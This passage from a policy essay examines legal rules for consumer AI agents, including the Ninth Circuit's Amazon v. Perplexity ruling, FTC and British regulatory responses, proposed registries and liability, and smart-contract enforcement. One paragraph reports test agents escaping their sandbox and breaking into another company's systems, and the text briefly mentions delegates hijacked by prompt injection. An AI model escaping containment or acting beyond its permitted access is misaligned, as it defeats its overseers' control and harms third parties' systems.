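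Platforms reply that they need to control who enters their systems. They can't easily tell a helpful delegate from one hijacked by a prompt injection, and thousands of delegates checking prices every minute could slow a site down for everyone. Amazon made the security argument in a court filing that called AI agents "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive", as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

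Marketplaces also have a financial reason to keep delegates out. On the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) points out that Amazon designs its shop to make people buy more than they came for, and that this doesn't work on a delegate. Suppose a marketplace earns an extra £3 from adverts and impulse purchases when a person visits, and nothing extra when a delegate does. If delegates replace people in a fifth of visits, the marketplace loses an average of 60p across all visits. It could reasonably charge delegates a fee to cover this, but the loss is a weak reason to ban them.

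One way to tell whether a platform's rule is meant to protect security or avoid competition is to check whether the platform's own delegate must follow it. A limit of ten requests a minute for everyone looks like a security measure, while a ban on every delegate except the platform's own looks like an attempt to avoid competition. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that Amazon itself offers "Buy for Me", which makes purchases on other retailers' websites for Amazon's users.

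### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The most important court case on access so far concerns the optional Assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The Assistant can find and buy products on Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the shop. Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon tried technical blocks, sent a formal warning letter, and sued in November 2025.

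Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. It had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, had obtained information, and had caused at least $5,000 in damage. In March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon's shop while the case continued. The judge followed an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling on Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. That ruling held that once Facebook objected, Power Ventures needed Facebook's permission too.

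On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court understood the Assistant:

1. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
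3. Those servers send back instructions, such as which button to press.
4. The Assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court decided that the user gained access with the Assistant's help, not that Perplexity gained access by using the Assistant as a tool. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to persons and the court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

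The judges also relied on the principle that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the hacking law, its users might have faced prosecution for helping. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as FindLaw (2026) reported, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

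The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law and its Californian equivalent, and the case went back to the district court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that also preserves Amazon's right to regulate its users through its terms of service.

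Maria might therefore gain little from a similar ruling in Britain, because a marketplace whose terms forbid delegates could still close her account. Goldman thinks that if websites use contracts to keep delegates out, people may break rules they have never read. But Goldman also thinks websites need a legal way to repel attacks, even if they will also use it against harmless visitors.

The court's reasoning also depends on where the software runs. Wu notes that many newer AI agents run on the provider's computers instead of the user's. The judges left open whether a provider's control over its agent could count as access in a different case. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that operators should avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their tools use.

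That is sound legal advice, but it encourages the wrong design, because a delegate in Maria's own browser is the hardest kind for a removal firm to recognise. An operator that contacts the firm from its own servers and signs each request so the firm can identify it takes a greater legal risk than one that stays hidden.

Wu would have courts presume that a delegate following its user's instructions has the user's right of access, wherever it runs. The website could overturn this presumption by showing that the operator had used the visit for its own purposes. For example, Maria's delegate could use her right of access to compare five removal quotes. If it also copied every price on the marketplace for a database that the operator sells, the operator would need its own permission.

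This test is better than the location of a server but harder to apply. A delegate that books the £1,100 firm to earn a commission is serving both Maria and the operator in the same visit. The marketplace also can't see Maria's instructions. Wu answers that the marketplace can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest once it sues. That is realistic for Amazon but much less so for a five-van removal firm.

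The EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the ruling because it considers users, not Perplexity, to be the tool's operators. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon. It argued in a brief, summarised in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents, and that the judges gave too little weight to evidence of Perplexity's control.

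### Who is responsible for a tool

Calling a delegate a tool means a person or company must be responsible for what it does, but leaves open which one. In the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the user was responsible. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also used the word "tool" in September 2026 to argue that companies can't blame their AI agents. When a tool does what someone told it to do, he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

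These positions are compatible if each party is responsible for what it controls, as a driver is for speeding and a carmaker is for brakes that fail. Maria should answer for telling her delegate to lie about the piano, and the operator should answer if the delegate invents the lie.

Some cases fit neither pattern. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Masnick compares this with the Morris worm, a program that disabled part of the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris wrote and released the worm himself, and a court convicted him under the hacking law, but no person at OpenAI decided to break in. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are badly suited to such cases because they require a person to access a computer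 intentionally.

Consumer protection law can avoid this problem, because it often depends on the effect on customers. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ferguson wants the FTC to use its existing powers, mainly Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Ferguson thinks new laws should wait until the old ones prove inadequate. According to reports in late September, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and cases in which agents escaped their test environments.

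Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face an unofficial federal standard for detailed logs. Keeping logs is wise, but that conclusion is too strong, because a chair's comments at a conference don't bind a court or the next chair. FTC policy can also change quickly. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, over Ferguson's dissent. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson in charge, it had cancelled the order.

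The FTC's sanctions are limited too, because it usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It can order the company to change and seek penalties if the company disobeys the order. An operator that secretly favoured its partners might therefore lose little the first time unless customers or state authorities also sued.

### British regulators and Meta's Muse

Four British regulators work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commission (ICO), which covers data protection, and Ofcom, which covers communications. On 30 October 2026 they published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint DRCF statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

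The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November, through the DRCF (2026), setting out what they expect of companies that launch such products. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open", and criticises the government for having no published position on delegates that use public services. Without one, the big technology companies will shape how a delegate applies for a benefit or contests a parking fine.

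The regulators' approach had its first big test on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) gave suppliers several duties:

- They must explain the product's risks and limitations when people sign up and while they use it.
- They must let users easily control what the agent can access and how much it can do alone.
- Their terms must match their advertising and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

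Maria's operator takes a legal risk if it advertises that its delegate "takes care of your whole move" but hides a clause in the terms making her responsible for every mistake. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks in advance, and after discussions it changed its terms to make them fairer. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) adds that Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The FCA warned technology firms to check whether their agents give financial advice, promote financial products or provide payment services. According to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026), a firm that does any of these can't escape financial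 regulation by calling itself a technology provider. This matters for Maria's insurance sub-delegate because arranging insurance as a business in Britain normally requires authorisation.

Businesses that use delegates to serve customers also have duties. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* summarises CMA guidance that businesses should have people regularly review an agent's performance, including the prices it quotes and how it handles refunds and complaints. The removal firm would therefore have to correct a delegate that kept adding £80 for stairs to fixed-price orders, even if another company had built it.

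Muse had been available in Britain for less than two weeks by early December, so there is little evidence of how well this oversight works. The early discussions produced changes to Meta's terms, which most customers could not achieve by complaining. But officials can't spend several weeks negotiating with every start-up. The ICO's scheme is also voluntary, although Meta must still comply with data protection law.

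The CMA has so far resisted broader reform. Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers* reports that the CMA considered sweeping new rules potentially "heavy-handed".

### The French competition authority's opinion

Consumer law deals with how a company treats its customers, but competition authorities also worry about how few companies customers can choose from. France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), published in English on 28 September, also describes how some agents are becoming platforms that let users reach information and other companies' services without leaving the agent.

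Supporters of a right to send a delegate usually worry about shops that block them. The French opinion suggests a second danger. If most customers find removal firms through three companies' delegates, a firm that those delegates never recommend may lose its business even though its website is open to everyone. A right of access for delegates would help Maria choose her representative, but it could also strengthen the companies that already dominate the market. Rules that grant this right may also need to require those companies to treat sellers fairly.

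The opinion is advisory, so it doesn't require any company to change. Its evidence on shopping is also early, because delegates that complete purchases were not yet available in France. The authority instead tested how two AI agents recommended products and cited their sources.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, putting their users' interests first. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

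The registry and the fiduciary duty support each other. A platform has a better case for refusing an unknown delegate than for refusing one whose operator has registered and accepted legal duties, and a regulator can withdraw the registration of an operator that breaks those duties. Warner proposed a similar arrangement in the ACCESS Act, which was first introduced in 2019 but never passed by Congress. It would have let people appoint another company to manage their accounts on large online platforms, and would have required that company to register with the FTC and accept duties towards its users.

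Warner released the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 as a discussion draft, which precedes a bill's formal introduction in Congress and has no legal force. Its wording could change a lot before any version becomes law, especially the definition of a trusted agent, which would determine how easily small companies could join the registry.

### Is liability enough?

The simplest policy would be to make operators pay for the harm their delegates cause and let them decide how to prevent it. An operator knows its delegate better than a regulator does, so it can find the cheapest way to prevent mistakes. Legislators also wouldn't have to choose a protocol that may be out of date two years later. The argument is strong for large operators that have plenty of money and whose customers can prove their losses.

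Liability gives small operators a much weaker incentive to prevent faults. Suppose an operator has £100,000 and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in its delegates costs customers £2 million. The average loss is £20,000 a year, but the operator can never pay more than £100,000, so its own average cost is only £1,000 a year. Tests that cost £4,000 a year and halve the risk would save customers and the operator a combined £10,000 a year. Only £500 of that would go to the operator, so it skips the tests.

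Compulsory insurance could fix this. If the insurer had to cover the full £2 million, a fair premium would be £20,000 a year, or £10,000 with the tests. The operator would save £6,000 by testing. But somebody would have to check that operators are insured, as British police do for cars by comparing registration numbers with a database of policies. A registry of operators would make the same check possible for delegates.

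The costs of registration fall hardest on small companies. If audits and paperwork cost £20,000 a year, an operator with a million customers pays 2p per customer, while one with a thousand pays £20. Small firms already struggle with privacy law. Companies that spoke with the DRCF called the British rules time-consuming, and smaller organisations, start-ups and sole traders particularly wanted clearer guidance.

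A sensible registry would therefore list operators instead of individual delegates, and require only a legal name, an address for complaints, an insurer and the public keys that identify their traffic from most of them. Only operators whose delegates commit large sums would need an audit. The threshold should apply to related companies combined, or a large operator could avoid an audit by splitting into smaller companies.

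**Open-source delegates.** Maria might download free software and run a delegate on her own laptop. She would then be both operator and principal, and there might be no company to register or sue. The EU's new law on defective products, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Even where the law applies, it covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a van.

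Holding volunteers liable for every use of their code would probably stop many of them from publishing it. Banning unregistered delegates would force Maria to use a company's product, which may serve her interests less well than software she controls. The removal firm doesn't need either rule, because it can accept her booking if she signs the mandate herself and her payment company approves the £950. Registration matters more when a business runs the same free software for thousands of customers, because that business is an operator and has chosen to earn money from the risk.

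**Cross-border dealings.** Suppose the operator of Maria's insurance sub-delegate is in the United States and the purchasing service it hired is in Singapore. British law generally lets a consumer sue at home if a foreign company markets its services to Britain. But if Maria wins, she may have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which wouldn't be worth doing for a £90 policy. Similarly, a national registry can't make a company in another country register.

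It can still affect whom local businesses deal with. British insurers could refuse orders from unregistered operators, and payment networks could require operators to register in a country whose checks meet an agreed standard. Honest operators from countries without a recognised registry would then lose customers through no fault of their own, but letting them post a bond instead would give them another way to qualify.

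**Capture by large firms.** Although a rule works better when everyone's software supports it, a government that made a protocol compulsory would also bind competitors to its next version, including any changes that suited its main contributors. Each of the three companies that lead the French authority's market figures has helped write a protocol. Anthropic created MCP, Google launched A2A and AP2, and OpenAI developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol with the payment company Stripe. Ferguson, who opposes new rules for now, warned against listening only to established companies about how they want to be regulated.

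Governments can avoid some of this by requiring a result and leaving the method open. The law could require a delegate to prove its authority, leave a record that both sides can check and stop when its principal revokes the mandate. AP2 might be one accepted way of doing this. EU product law often works this way. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement, while others may show that they meet it differently. But two systems can both satisfy the law and still be unable to communicate. For messages that every delegate must understand, such as "this mandate has been revoked", a single compulsory format is probably worth the loss of choice.

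Liability should therefore come first, but it also needs insurance for operators that could never pay for the harm they might cause, and a registry to show who is insured. The case for requiring every operator to get a licence before starting is much weaker, because nobody has shown that the harm prevented would outweigh the added costs and lost competition.

### Enforcement by smart contract

Some researchers want software to enforce the rules when no single court or company can. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that belong to different owners and deal with one another on the open internet. It divides power in three, roughly as a constitution does:

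1. The agents propose and agree on rules, which they write as smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met.
2. Ordinary software carries out the contracts, so no language model can reinterpret them halfway through.
3. People judge disputes, and a recorded chain of ownership links every agent to a person or organisation that answers for it.

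Maria's sub-delegate might have to lock £100 in such a contract before it starts work. If the sub-delegate fails to deliver a policy with the insurer's signature by 10 December, the contract sends Maria the £100. She wouldn't need to find a court in Singapore or persuade a company to cooperate.

AgentCity's test setting is a simulated economy in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. This is a reasonable way to study whether agents can govern themselves under rules they helped to write, but it can't show whether removal firms and insurers would join, or whether the contracts would withstand real criminals. So far, AgentCity is best understood as a detailed design for enforcement, with no evidence from actual trade.

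Smart contracts can also enforce mistakes in their code. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, to take cryptocurrency worth more than $50 million. The code allowed this, so people had to overrule it. Most of the Ethereum community agreed to alter the blockchain's record and return the money.

A contract can also act only on information that someone reports to it. It can check the insurer's signature, but a person or another AI system has to report whether the policy covers a piano. Any penalty is limited to the money locked in the contract. If the sub-delegate's mistake leaves a £3,000 piano uninsured, the contract can pay Maria only the £100 it holds. To recover the other £2,900, she needs the owner at the end of the recorded chain to be a real company, with assets, in a country where she can sue.
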